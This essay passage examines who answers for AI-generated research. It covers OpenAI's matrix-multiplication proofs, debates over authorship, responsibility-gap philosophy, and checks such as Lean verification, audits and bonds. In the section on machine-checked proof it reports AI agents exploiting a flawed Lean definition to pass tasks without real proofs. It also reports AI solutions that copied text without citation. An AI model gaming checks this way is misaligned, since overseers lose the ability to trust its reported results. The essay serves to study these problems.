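Outsiders have supplied some of the missing explanations. One October result was a faster way to multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), which takes about *n*^(9/4) steps for two *n* × *n* matrices. Three weeks later, the computer scientist Shpilka (2026) wrote and signed a separate account of the method, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Readers can now ask Shpilka about that account, though Shpilka had no duty to write it and isn't accountable for OpenAI's paper.

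On 24 November OpenAI posted a 111-page preprint proving that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026) explains the result for general readers in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In the course of the proof, the model also proved another major result, that the work a computer circuit needs to check whether all the items in a list are different grows faster than the list. This settled a question open since the 1970s. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI noticed the second result until two outside mathematicians read the proof and pointed it out.

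This did no harm, and mathematicians also sometimes miss the significance of their own work. But a company that overlooks a breakthrough in its own paper could just as easily overlook an idea that belongs to someone else. Checking this paper has also depended partly on outsiders. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the team independently rebuilt the Lean proof. OpenAI's version of the list result covered a related type of network, so the team formally linked it to ordinary circuits. The team listed human peer review as still to be done.

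### Whether the author has to be human

The Leiden Declaration, released in June, says that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". By the end of July, more than 3,300 mathematicians and the International Mathematical Union had endorsed it.

Gowers did not sign. According to Harris's discussion of the objection in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Gowers imagines an AI system that reads the literature, chooses problems, solves them and has a computer verify its proofs. A human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales, another mathematician who did not sign, agrees. Both regard an AI system as the legitimate author of the unit distance result.

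Harris replies that "author" is a social convention, so mathematicians have to decide politically who can be one. He would admit only humans. He thinks an author must intend to be one, so a pile of blocks that fell and happened to spell out a proof would not qualify. He also notes that nobody suggested blaming the tank for the gas leak at Bhopal in India, though courts spent decades working out who was responsible.

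Gowers could accept that point about the tank, because nothing has leaked in his example. The August results are a stronger objection to his view. Lean had checked all ten proofs, yet someone still had to add citations and withdraw a false claim that there had been no progress for a decade. A person or company therefore still has work to answer for even when a proof is certainly correct. Gowers's argument about credit is stronger, since Harris's rule would either leave a proof like May's without an author or credit people who didn't find it.

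A third view is that a company that publishes mathematics should answer for it as an author does. Fournier-Facio holds that OpenAI is "now fully participating in high-level research" and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. A company is well suited to this in some ways, because it can correct papers long after the employees who worked on them have left. To do what a good author does, though, it would also have to name someone who can discuss the argument and accept responsibility for attribution as well as correctness. Anthropic's results have more often had a person's name attached. For example, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) attributes November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to "Alpöge/Anthropic".

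Computational Complexity suggests that a company should stop being the author of its model's results once it releases the model to the public, because the model is then a tool. This rule makes more sense for responsibility than for credit. Before the release, only the company can run the model, inspect its records and decide what to publish. Afterwards, the user makes those decisions. The rule is odd for credit because the same model could find the same proof before or after the release.

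### Academics who signed for a model's ideas

Two papers in quantum cryptography credit GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available OpenAI model, with their core ideas, but the researchers who used it signed them as authors. Both papers concern encryption that prevents a thief from splitting a stolen message into two copies that both become readable once someone reveals the key. Researchers knew this was possible, but the existing methods were inefficient or depended on unproven assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote one paper, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai wrote the other. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that they submitted their papers about three hours apart.

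Ragavan had once tried to solve the problem himself. He let the model work for two hours at a time, checked its progress, redirected it when necessary, and then reorganised its draft. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions. They refined and verified the result, and they state in the paper that they take responsibility for its claims.

Like OpenAI in August, these authors credited a model with the ideas and took responsibility themselves. But they also put their own names on the papers and had the expertise to answer questions about them. This would be hard to do for 372 problems at once.

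Having a specialist sign the paper also helped with attribution. Just before posting it, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier in the year, so the new work added only a proof that the scheme was more secure than anyone had shown. Miller's 2016 argument was not recognised in this way, although OpenAI's staff also included mathematicians. Ananth had a chance of recognising the scheme because he worked in the field, and he had a reason to mention it because he was about to sign the paper personally.

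## Whether a person can answer for a claim they cannot check

Ananth and Sahai could follow the proof they signed. Many people who sign AI-generated claims can't follow the work behind them, either because they lack the training or because nobody knows how the system reached its answer. Journals, funders and courts may treat the signers as responsible anyway, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense.

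### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if the person had some control over it and knew the relevant facts about what they were doing. A driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack at the wheel fails the control condition, and a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle fails the knowledge condition.

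*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that when a machine can learn, there can be nobody who meets these conditions. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user, because it describes what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to explode. No manual can describe exactly what a machine will do if it keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that learns from a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building gave a wrong command. Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap,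 because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

Another of Matthias's examples was a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. He rejected the idea of having a pathologist confirm each diagnosis, because the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and if one were always available nobody would need the program. His argument is less convincing for research, where people often use AI to save time on work that an expert could check. It does apply when a system finds something that nobody available could have found or can now follow.

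The gap is narrower in science than in Matthias's examples, because his lift acts directly on people, whereas an AI-generated claim normally reaches readers only when somebody publishes it. A researcher who can't explain a model's output still controls whether to publish it and knows whether anyone has checked it. They therefore meet both conditions for the decision to publish, even if they meet neither for the mistake inside the model's analysis. Readers can fairly blame them for presenting an unchecked result as established. But if nobody can say why the result should be true, a gap in answerability remains.

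### Three replies to Matthias

Some philosophers deny that there is an accountability gap. Uwe Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, argues that designers and companies are fully responsible for their AI systems because their choices made the systems work as they do. Excusing them because they can't follow every computation could make them complacent about testing.

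Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are too many responsible people, not too few. On his view, someone is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver still owes the family an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed. When a self-driving lorry hits someone, engineers, testers and users may all owe such an answer.

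Kiener doesn't require the answer to be a sophisticated explanation. That standard may suit a grieving family, who want acknowledgement and assurance. But a scientist whose experiment failed because of a false claim wants to know which step was wrong, and ten people who each explain that they took care may be unable to tell her.

Another reply is that someone can volunteer to fill the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could take "blank check" responsibility by accepting blame in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They compared this to a patient who consents to the risks of an operation. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objected that blame requires fault. People can blame a careless commander without any declaration, and a declaration can't make it fair to blame a commander who wasn't careless. But Kiener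 argued that people can make themselves answerable at will, before or after the harm, much as they can give permission simply by consenting.

Kiener seems right on both points, and authorship already works partly this way. Authors who accept the ICMJE's fourth criterion promise to help resolve questions about the paper. That promise creates a duty, but they may still lack the knowledge to answer the questions well.

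A third reply is that some responsibility gaps are acceptable. John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that machines can sometimes relieve people of choices in which every option wrongs someone. Choosing which of two patients gets the last ventilator might be an example. Few scientific claims involve such a choice, but scientists accept a similar gap in blame. A careful trial can reach a false conclusion by chance, and nobody deserves blame for it. The researchers still have to correct the paper, so people can have a duty to fix an error even when nobody is to blame for it.

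These replies do not fully address one another because they concern different senses of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon (2025) conclude in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology.

### The case that a signature without understanding is empty

If a reader asks an author why a result is true and the author can only cite an AI model's output, the author's signature seems to have added nothing. The reader could have got that output from the model.

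Marcin Mirończuk argues in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that contributors are only nominally responsible for a claim unless they have enough access to the reasons behind it. Authorial warrant is the ability to understand, justify and defend a particular claim. A practical test is whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification.

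Warrant matters most where a model has shaped the substance of a paper. To identify these cases, Mirończuk distinguishes routine from cognitive delegation. Formatting and language editing are normally routine. Delegation becomes cognitive when a researcher relies on the output to choose a hypothesis or method, interpret data, or decide which sources to believe. The same task can be routine or cognitive, depending on how the researcher uses the output. Suppose a model lists sixty possible references. The delegation is routine if the author judges each one and searches elsewhere for others, but cognitive if the author concludes from the list that nobody has found contrary evidence. Cognitive delegation is permissible, but the author needs a check that suits the task, such as testing the code or comparing rival interpretations.

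This is a better dividing line than one based on the type of tool or the stage of research, because it depends on how the model could have made the paper wrong. Its weakness is that often only the author knows how they used the output, and they may not have noticed relying on it.

Tursunbayeva (2026), in *Beyond AI disclosure*, proposes a rule that a named human must be able to reconstruct and defend each claim that enters the scholarly record, because "no gain in efficiency justifies a published claim that no human can defend". The article criticises policies that ban AI, require disclosure, or ask only whether the result is valid, because none of them ensures that anyone can defend the claim. The position Morgan-Thomas took on the Kozminski University panel comes from the same article.

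An author may also sincerely but wrongly believe they have this ability. Messeri and Crockett warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI could lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. Someone who has read a model's fluent explanation can often repeat it, but may not realize until the first unexpected question that they can't explain anything beyond it. In a small study of essay writing that Mirończuk cites, people who had used a language model were less able to quote what they had just written. The participants weren't experienced scientists, so this is weak evidence about research.

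Mirończuk suggests questioning authors live, without a model to help them, but acknowledges that nobody has tested how well this reveals warrant. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, also favour talks and oral examinations. By their account, the AI system Claude suggested the wording of their paper's central definition and drafted several sections from points they supplied. Heidari presented a draft to colleagues, whose questions led her to add an objection and revise several passages. That talk is better evidence that she can defend the paper than its statement about AI use, which Claude also drafted.

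### Hardwig on colleagues nobody can check

The main difficulty for a strict rule about understanding is that scientists constantly rely on work they can't check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) argued that this is often rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reason to think an expert has good reasons for it. The layperson's evidence is then about the expert rather than the claim. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

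Hardwig applied this to scientists themselves, using a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then split into five groups to find 47 events involving charmed particles. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the paper arrived at a given number. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps even fully understanding the claim, or only the group knows it. Levy's argument about AI authorship starts from the same kind of collaboration.

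If Hardwig is right, an author must sometimes be allowed to defend a claim by pointing to someone else's competence. But he also wrote that a sound chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. An author can name a statistician they relied on, but if they relied on an AI system, there may be no person who has examined the evidence.

Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a new problem in scientists' use of opaque AI. Koskinen distinguishes trust in a colleague, which can be betrayed, from reliance on a rope, which can only be disappointed. In a 1991 paper that Koskinen quotes, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Scientists may also rely on instruments they don't understand if somebody trustworthy understands them and takes responsibility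 for them, but nobody fully understands how an opaque AI system reaches its results.

Peters replies that this asks too much. Taking responsibility for a system could mean fully understanding its internal workings, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. If it required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for a human researcher either, since people don't fully understand their own thinking. Scientists cope with this through training, replication and other outside checks, and they can apply similar checks to AI.

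Ortmann argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists can reasonably rely on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, without trusting anyone to understand everything it learned, because its reliability is established. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) likewise accepts that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and concludes that such knowledge can be strongly opaque.

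Peters and Ortmann are right that nobody needs to know how a model computes its answers. The chain can end with people who have evidence that the system is reliable on questions of a given kind. This works well for AlphaFold because researchers can compare its predictions with many protein structures measured by others. It works less well for a research agent that chooses a new question, new data and a new method each time, because the agent may have no track record on anything similar. A chemist who only buys access to such an agent may also be unable to monitor or control it as Peters requires.

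Heidari and Mohseni object that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, which they regard as an aim of science in its own right. When one scientist depends on another, somebody in the community still understands the work and can answer questions about it. Their objection is a good reason for people to study AI results, but a claim can be well supported before anyone has finished studying it.

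### Parents, employers and ministers

People also answer for things they neither did nor understood. A parent may have to pay when a three-year-old damages a neighbour's property, although, as Peters points out, a child's brain is harder to understand than any existing AI system. An employer pays for an employee's negligence. A government minister answers to parliament for a decision by an official the minister has never met. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) similarly argues that who did the thinking doesn't determine who is morally responsible.

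These examples show that responsibility doesn't always require understanding, but none of them is much like asserting that a scientific claim is true. A parent who pays for a broken window is answering for the supervision and the damage, not claiming that the child had a good reason to throw the ball. The minister can ask the official for reasons and pass them on, so somebody still has the explanation. An author normally tells readers that the result is right, and paying for the damage later would not make a wrong result right.

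The best argument for this kind of responsibility is that someone who will have to pay for errors has a reason to choose reliable methods, even if they can't follow those methods. Suppose a company guarantees AI-generated claims and pays £1 million whenever one fails. It can use a system whose claims fail 10% of the time, or spend £30,000 more per claim on one whose claims fail 4% of the time. The company should buy the better system, because it reduces the average payout by £60,000 per claim, which is more than the extra £30,000.

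That assumes that every failure is discovered. If only 40% are, the better system saves £24,000 per claim and is no longer worth its price. In general, let *p* and *q* be the failure rates of the worse and better systems, *L* the payment for each failure, *d* the share of failures discovered, and *c* the extra cost per claim. The guarantor gains from the better system only if *d*(*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*. In science *d* is often low, because few people repeat published work. The guarantor must also know roughly what *p* and *q* are and be free to choose between the systems. A junior researcher who has to use whatever the laboratory bought would be a moral crumple zone, penalised for the failures of a system they did not choose.

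### Three things a signer can vouch for

Some of this disagreement arises because a signature can mean different things. A signer can vouch for the claim, by giving reasons to believe it and defending them. A signer can vouch for the process, by stating how people and machines produced and checked the result and how reliable that process is. Or a signer can promise compensation if the claim fails, without saying whether they think it is true.

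Suppose an AI system analyses gene activity in tumour samples and proposes that blocking a protein, K, would slow a type of lung cancer. The biologist who signs the paper knows a great deal about cells but can't follow the system's analysis.

A biologist who vouches for the process can state which samples and which version of the system she used, and who set the rules for excluding data. King wants every factual statement in a machine-written paper to be traceable to a publication, a dataset, a recorded experiment, an analysis that others can run, or a formally verified deduction. A reader who suspects an error can use such a record to look for it. The biologist may need a statistician to judge whether the tests of the system were adequate, and the statistician should then sign for that part.

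Readers also need the system's success rate on proposals like this one, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proteins are real targets, and the system correctly picks 9 of them but also wrongly picks 10 others. It classified about 99% of the proteins correctly, yet only 9 of its 19 proposals, or 47%, are real targets. A company deciding whether to spend money on K would want to know the 47% figure.

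To vouch for the claim, the biologist needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's output. She could switch off the gene for K in cultured tumour cells and see whether they grow more slowly than untreated ones. Suppose 80% of real targets and 10% of false ones pass this test. Of the 19 proposals, an average of 7.2 real targets and 1 false one would pass, so a target that passes has an 88% chance of being real. Passing would make the claim much more credible, even if she hadn't followed the model's analysis. Peters notes that scientists often don't mind where an idea came from if they test it properly.

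The 88% figure depends on the experiment and the model going wrong for different reasons. If the model was trained on earlier experiments on the same cells, some peculiarity of those cells could cause errors in both. The biologist must also limit what she claims. She can personally defend the statement that removing K slowed growth in these cells, but not yet the statement that blocking K will help patients.

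Finally, the biologist's employer could promise to refund a company that licenses the target if the company can't reproduce the result within a year. The offer suggests some confidence in the result, but it doesn't explain to a rival scientist why K matters. It also does little for a patient who joins a useless trial, because money can't restore the lost time.

| What the signer vouches for | What the signer needs | What the reader gets | What the reader may still lack |
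|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Reasons that don't rest on the model's word | Someone who can explain and defend the claim | Payment if it is wrong |
| The process | Records, relevant test results and the competence to judge them | An estimate of reliability and a way to trace errors | An explanation of why the claim is true |
| Compensation | Money or insurance | Payment if the claim fails | A direct reason to believe it |

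A signature without understanding therefore does not support the claim, but it can still support the process or serve as a promise to pay. It misleads readers when they mistake one kind of signature for another, which is easy to do with an ordinary list of authors. Most readers would take the biologist's name to mean that she could defend the conclusion. If she can defend only the cell experiment and the records, she should say so.

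Tursunbayeva's rule is reasonable if defending a claim can mean giving good evidence that it is true, but too strict if it means explaining why it is true. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. Those doctors could still defend the claim that it worked. Heidari and Mohseni would label such findings as verified but not yet understood, and would require any paper that relies on one to say so.

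### If AI judgement becomes better than any checker's

So far, a person who understands a claim has been better placed to vouch for it than one who doesn't. That could change if AI systems came to judge scientific claims more accurately than any person. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, of which 10 are false. A human expert catches 8 of the false ones but wrongly rejects about 30 (3%) of the 990 sound ones. The check is worthwhile only if publishing a false claim does nearly four times as much harm as losing a sound one. That may well be true of claims about drug doses. If the system improves until only 1 claim in 1,000 is false, the same expert would reject about 37 sound claims for each false one caught.

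Human checks would be more useful if rejecting a claim led to an experiment instead of ending the matter. An experiment can expose a mistake by a system much cleverer than the person running the experiment, because whether cells grow in a dish doesn't depend on who made the prediction. This is harder for claims that take decades to test, such as those about a drug's long-term effects, and for these readers would depend most on the system's record on other claims.

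Heidari and Mohseni deliberately assume that AI is more accurate than human researchers, and still want a named author to answer for each conclusion, with real authority to reject the AI's proposals. But an author who overruled the more accurate AI would usually be wrong, and one who never did would be hard to tell apart from someone with automation bias. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a system's past accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy in new areas, and that people need a way to confirm its reliability without relying wholly on the system itself. That is a strong reason to keep people who understand the field, but it doesn't require one of them to understand every claim before publication.

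Better systems might also do some of the explaining. If a system could explain its reasoning faithfully, the biologist's readers could question it directly and might get better answers than she could give. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a future system able to answer for its claims as scientists do would have a strong case for membership in the scientific community.

The human signer would then mostly vouch for the process. Someone would still have to choose the system, keep testing it, and decide which questions to use it for. A person can have both control and knowledge when making those decisions. Readers could fairly blame the biologist for using a system on a kind of cancer nobody had tested it on, but not for missing an error that no person could have found.

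## Alternatives to an individual's signature

A signature on a scientific claim is supposed to provide explanation, correction, deterrence and sometimes compensation. When nobody can honestly sign for an AI-generated claim, journals and funders could try to get these in other ways.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check the argument. Mathematicians began to disagree about this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving two neighbouring regions the same one. Computers spent more than a thousand hours on the proof's 1,834 cases, and some mathematicians refused to accept an argument that nobody could check by hand. But Ulrich Schmidt, working on a master's thesis, later found a significant error in the part that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken published a correction in 1989.

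In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner rewrote the proof of the four color theorem in Coq, a proof assistant that passes every step to a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic. Anyone who trusts it no longer has to trust Appel and Haken's programs or the pages checked by hand.

The Kepler conjecture holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, but the full proof didn't appear until 2006 because the referees struggled to verify it, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015). Hales announced in 2003 that he would produce a version a computer could check, and a large team finished it in 2014. Checking the main statement takes about five hours on an ordinary processor, but checking the inequalities it relies on took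 around 5,000 processor-hours.

AI agents have made this work much faster. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, lists Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups among the results that agents helped to formalise in 2026. But the kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement says what the paper says. For example, this short Lean theorem seems to prove that a shop never makes a loss:

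```
theorem never_a_loss (takings costs : Nat) :
    0 ≤ takings - costs := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts the proof because `Nat` means the natural numbers, which have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The proof is valid, but the shop can still go bankrupt. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found both this kind of subtraction and missing conditions in widely used collections of Lean problems. Their software certified 398 defects, including false statements and statements that held only because their assumptions contradicted each other.

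Experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal versions of 50 published theorems by hand and reviewed each one in depth. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. AI agents can also exploit a bad definition. In one research project cited by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because a definition allowed a shortcut.

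Even when a theorem is right, the paper about it may contain errors. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's written proof about fluid flow with the Lean version. A lemma in the paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs five. They conclude that Lean established the theorem by a somewhat different route, so a mathematician who borrows the paper's lemma is relying on something Lean never checked. They don't allege that the paper is wrong.

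Checking a formal statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition, powers and equality, so most mathematicians could confirm its formal version in minutes. Guu's moonshine theorem takes three lines to state, but its terms depend on definitions spread across two large libraries, and a later update to either could change what they mean. Guu concludes that the community has to trust the people who maintain those libraries. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) runs to 1.9 million lines, too long for anyone to sensibly read through. It limits its authors' responsibility to the definitions and the target theorem, and relies on the kernel to check the proof. People can meet this commitment because it covers much less than the whole proof.

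Sometimes only the author knows what a statement means. When a paper was ambiguous, Browning and colleagues asked the people who wrote it. They could not have done this for a manuscript that came from a single prompt to an internal model.

A proof assistant also does not check who had the idea first. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project that used AI to screen 700 of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open. The project counted 13 as dealt with, but for 8 of these the AI had only found an already published solution. In November 2025, Nguyễn announced in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that an AI system had proved another Erdős problem in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formalisation, replied that somebody should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Terence Tao explained, in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic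 math puzzle*, that Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

Formal proofs are also poor explanations. A good intermediate claim shortens a proof and helps a reader follow it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that intermediate claims lengthened 40% of the OpenAI proofs in a sample, compared with 13% of those in Lean's main human-written library. Someone usually has to translate a formal proof for readers, as Sothanaphan (2026) did for an AI system's Lean proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

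This method suits mathematics, cryptography, software, and the theoretical parts of other fields. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) applies it to system identification, the branch of engineering that builds models from measured data. The method can expose errors as well as confirm results. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a test of its software on a machine-learning paper by the same team. The software proved 20 of the 29 results and showed that two others were false and could not be repaired. Lean could confirm the arithmetic behind a drug dose, but not any claim about the patients.

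### Records that let others rerun the work

When a claim rests on data, a laboratory could publish a record of how the AI system reached it. A useful record would include the prompts, the exact model version, the code, the raw data and everything the system discarded. Anyone with the skill and computing power could then repeat the work and look for any step where it went wrong.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows what a good record involves. The researchers ran four AI systems themselves on ten unpublished mathematical problems, using fresh cloud computers and allowing no human help once a run had started. They released the solutions, costs, logs, referees' reports and the systems' code, though not the underlying models. Readers can therefore be fairly sure that the systems worked alone. It also helps to record dates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*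 (2026) gives the date of each solution, and all of them are later than the tested models' training cutoffs, so no model could have memorised a published answer.

But the logs did not show which proofs were correct, so Abouzaid and colleagues needed about 30 expert referees to grade 39 solutions. The referees found that the systems tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Several solutions to one problem also copied phrases, terms and labels, without citation, from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem.

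Records can also mislead. Suppose an agent analyses pure noise 20 times, and each analysis has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" result. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A researcher could then publish a complete and accurate log of one significant run and leave out the other 19. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to register every run before it starts, ideally with somebody outside the laboratory.

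Reruns also become impossible if a company withdraws the model, and even the same model may give a different answer to the same prompt. Laboratories can guard against withdrawal by using models they can download and archive, or by making sure that the final analysis is ordinary code that runs without the model. Another chemist could discover from such code that the agent had thrown out a third of the measurements. *When disclosure rules are not enough* points out that even a complete record doesn't establish that any contributor understood the claim. Relying on records suits computational research best, because a rerun there can be cheap.

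### Random audits

Nobody can check every claim, but a funder or journal could check a random sample. If a share *f* of claims are flawed and it checks *n* claims, the chance of finding at least one flawed claim is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

| Share of claims that are flawed | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
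| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures apply only if a check never misses a flaw. If checks miss half of the flaws, detecting a 1% flaw rate takes 598 checks. A small batch needs slightly fewer checks. If 7 of 722 manuscripts were flawed, about 250 perfect checks would be enough. An auditor who found no flaws in 299 checks could be fairly confident that less than 1% of the claims were flawed, but still wouldn't know which ones.

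In laboratory science, 299 checks would be a huge amount of work. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, but after eight years had completed only 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to repeat it without asking the authors. Replication therefore depends on either a very detailed record or someone who can answer questions.

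Audits can also deter carelessness, even if they cover few papers. Suppose a researcher saves £2,000 worth of time by not checking an agent's analysis. Suppose also that a funder audits 5% of papers, and its auditors notice a skipped check 80% of the time. The researcher has a 4% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must exceed £2,000 / 0.04, or £50,000, for skipping the check to cost more than it saves on average.

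The penalty would have to be much larger if the funder punished only wrong results. If 10% of unchecked papers are wrong, compared with 2% of checked ones, skipping the check raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.08, or 0.32%, and the penalty would have to exceed £625,000. In general, the penalty must exceed *s*/(*ad*) when auditors look for missing checks and *s*/(*adq*) when they look for wrong results, where *s* is what the researcher saves, *a* is the share of papers audited, *d* is the chance that an audit detects the problem and *q* is the extra chance of error from skipping the check.

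It is therefore better to audit whether people did the checks they promised, which also avoids punishing a careful researcher for bad luck. A £50,000 penalty is still severe, though losing a grant could cost a laboratory that much. If the funder audited 20% of papers, a £12,500 penalty would be enough, and people may pay more attention to a likely penalty than to a larger but unlikely one.

### A guarantor with money at stake

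An institution could replace the individual signer. If a laboratory, university or company were strictly liable for its false claims, injured people would no longer have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the claim caused the harm.

German law already requires the sponsor of a drug trial to insure participants against injury regardless of fault, with cover of at least €500,000 for a death or permanent disability. This works because the sponsor knows who the participants are and what could happen to them. Readers of a paper are much harder to insure, because nobody knows who will rely on it or for what.

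An insurer could also do some of the checking, by refusing cover to laboratories that keep no logs or charging them more. This would need reliable data on how often each kind of claim fails, which don't exist for a new research agent. Errors may also come in clusters. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 scientific claims for £100,000 each and expects 1% to fail, at a cost of £10 million. If most of the laboratories use the same model and a hidden fault makes 20% of the claims fail, the insurer owes £200 million.

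A bond avoids the risk that the guarantor can't or won't pay. Before they start to dig, coal-mining companies in the US must post money for restoring the land. A company publishing AI-generated results could likewise deposit £50,000 for each one with an independent trustee, who would return it after five years unless someone had shown the result to be wrong. A company that expected 2% of its results to be shown wrong would expect to lose an average of £1,000 per result, compared with £10,000 for a company that expected 20%. Readers could therefore infer something about a company's confidence from its willingness to post a bond.

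The trustee would need a clear way to decide whether a claim had failed, which is easy for a melting point but hard for a theory of depression. Bonds would also favour the rich. OpenAI could easily afford £18.6 million to cover 372 results at £50,000 each, but a doctoral student could not afford a single bond. Universities could post bonds for their own researchers, which would give them a reason to supervise AI use more closely.

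None of these payments is a substitute for explaining the work. An organisation would also have to keep someone on staff who could answer questions about it, and replace that person when they left.

### Paying people to find errors

For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has sent $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. The ERROR project, which researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, applies the idea to published papers. It pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine a paper's data, code and reasoning, and up to 2,500 more for serious errors. The authors also receive a small payment for taking part, and more if the reviewer finds no serious errors.

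This gives someone the time and motive to look hard for errors, which ordinary peer review rarely does. Its main weakness is that authors have to agree to it. Those who suspect problems in their own work are the most likely to refuse, so the results don't show how common errors are in general. A journal could fix this by making consent a condition of publication.

AI has also made it easy to submit false reports. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. A bounty for scientific papers would face the same problem unless people had to pay a small deposit with each report and lost it if the report was baseless.

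### Review by independent AI systems

AI systems might find errors in papers for much less money, but early results were poor. In a 2025 test by Guijin Son and colleagues on 83 papers with known serious errors, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known one. Some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed.

Newer models do much better, at least on mathematics. The models that audited Browning and colleagues' 50 statements found errors that human specialists had missed. They also found that 7 of the published theorems were false as printed, mostly because they omitted trivial assumptions. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether Lean statements matched the mathematics they were meant to express. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of 197 cases correctly. In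 one mismatch they mention, from OpenAI's own collection, a manuscript requires a two-dimensional shape but the formal version omits the condition, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges.

That score may be slightly too high. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, drafted the answer key, and a person decided only the cases it marked as uncertain. If both models misread a definition the same way, the test would count the mistake as correct.

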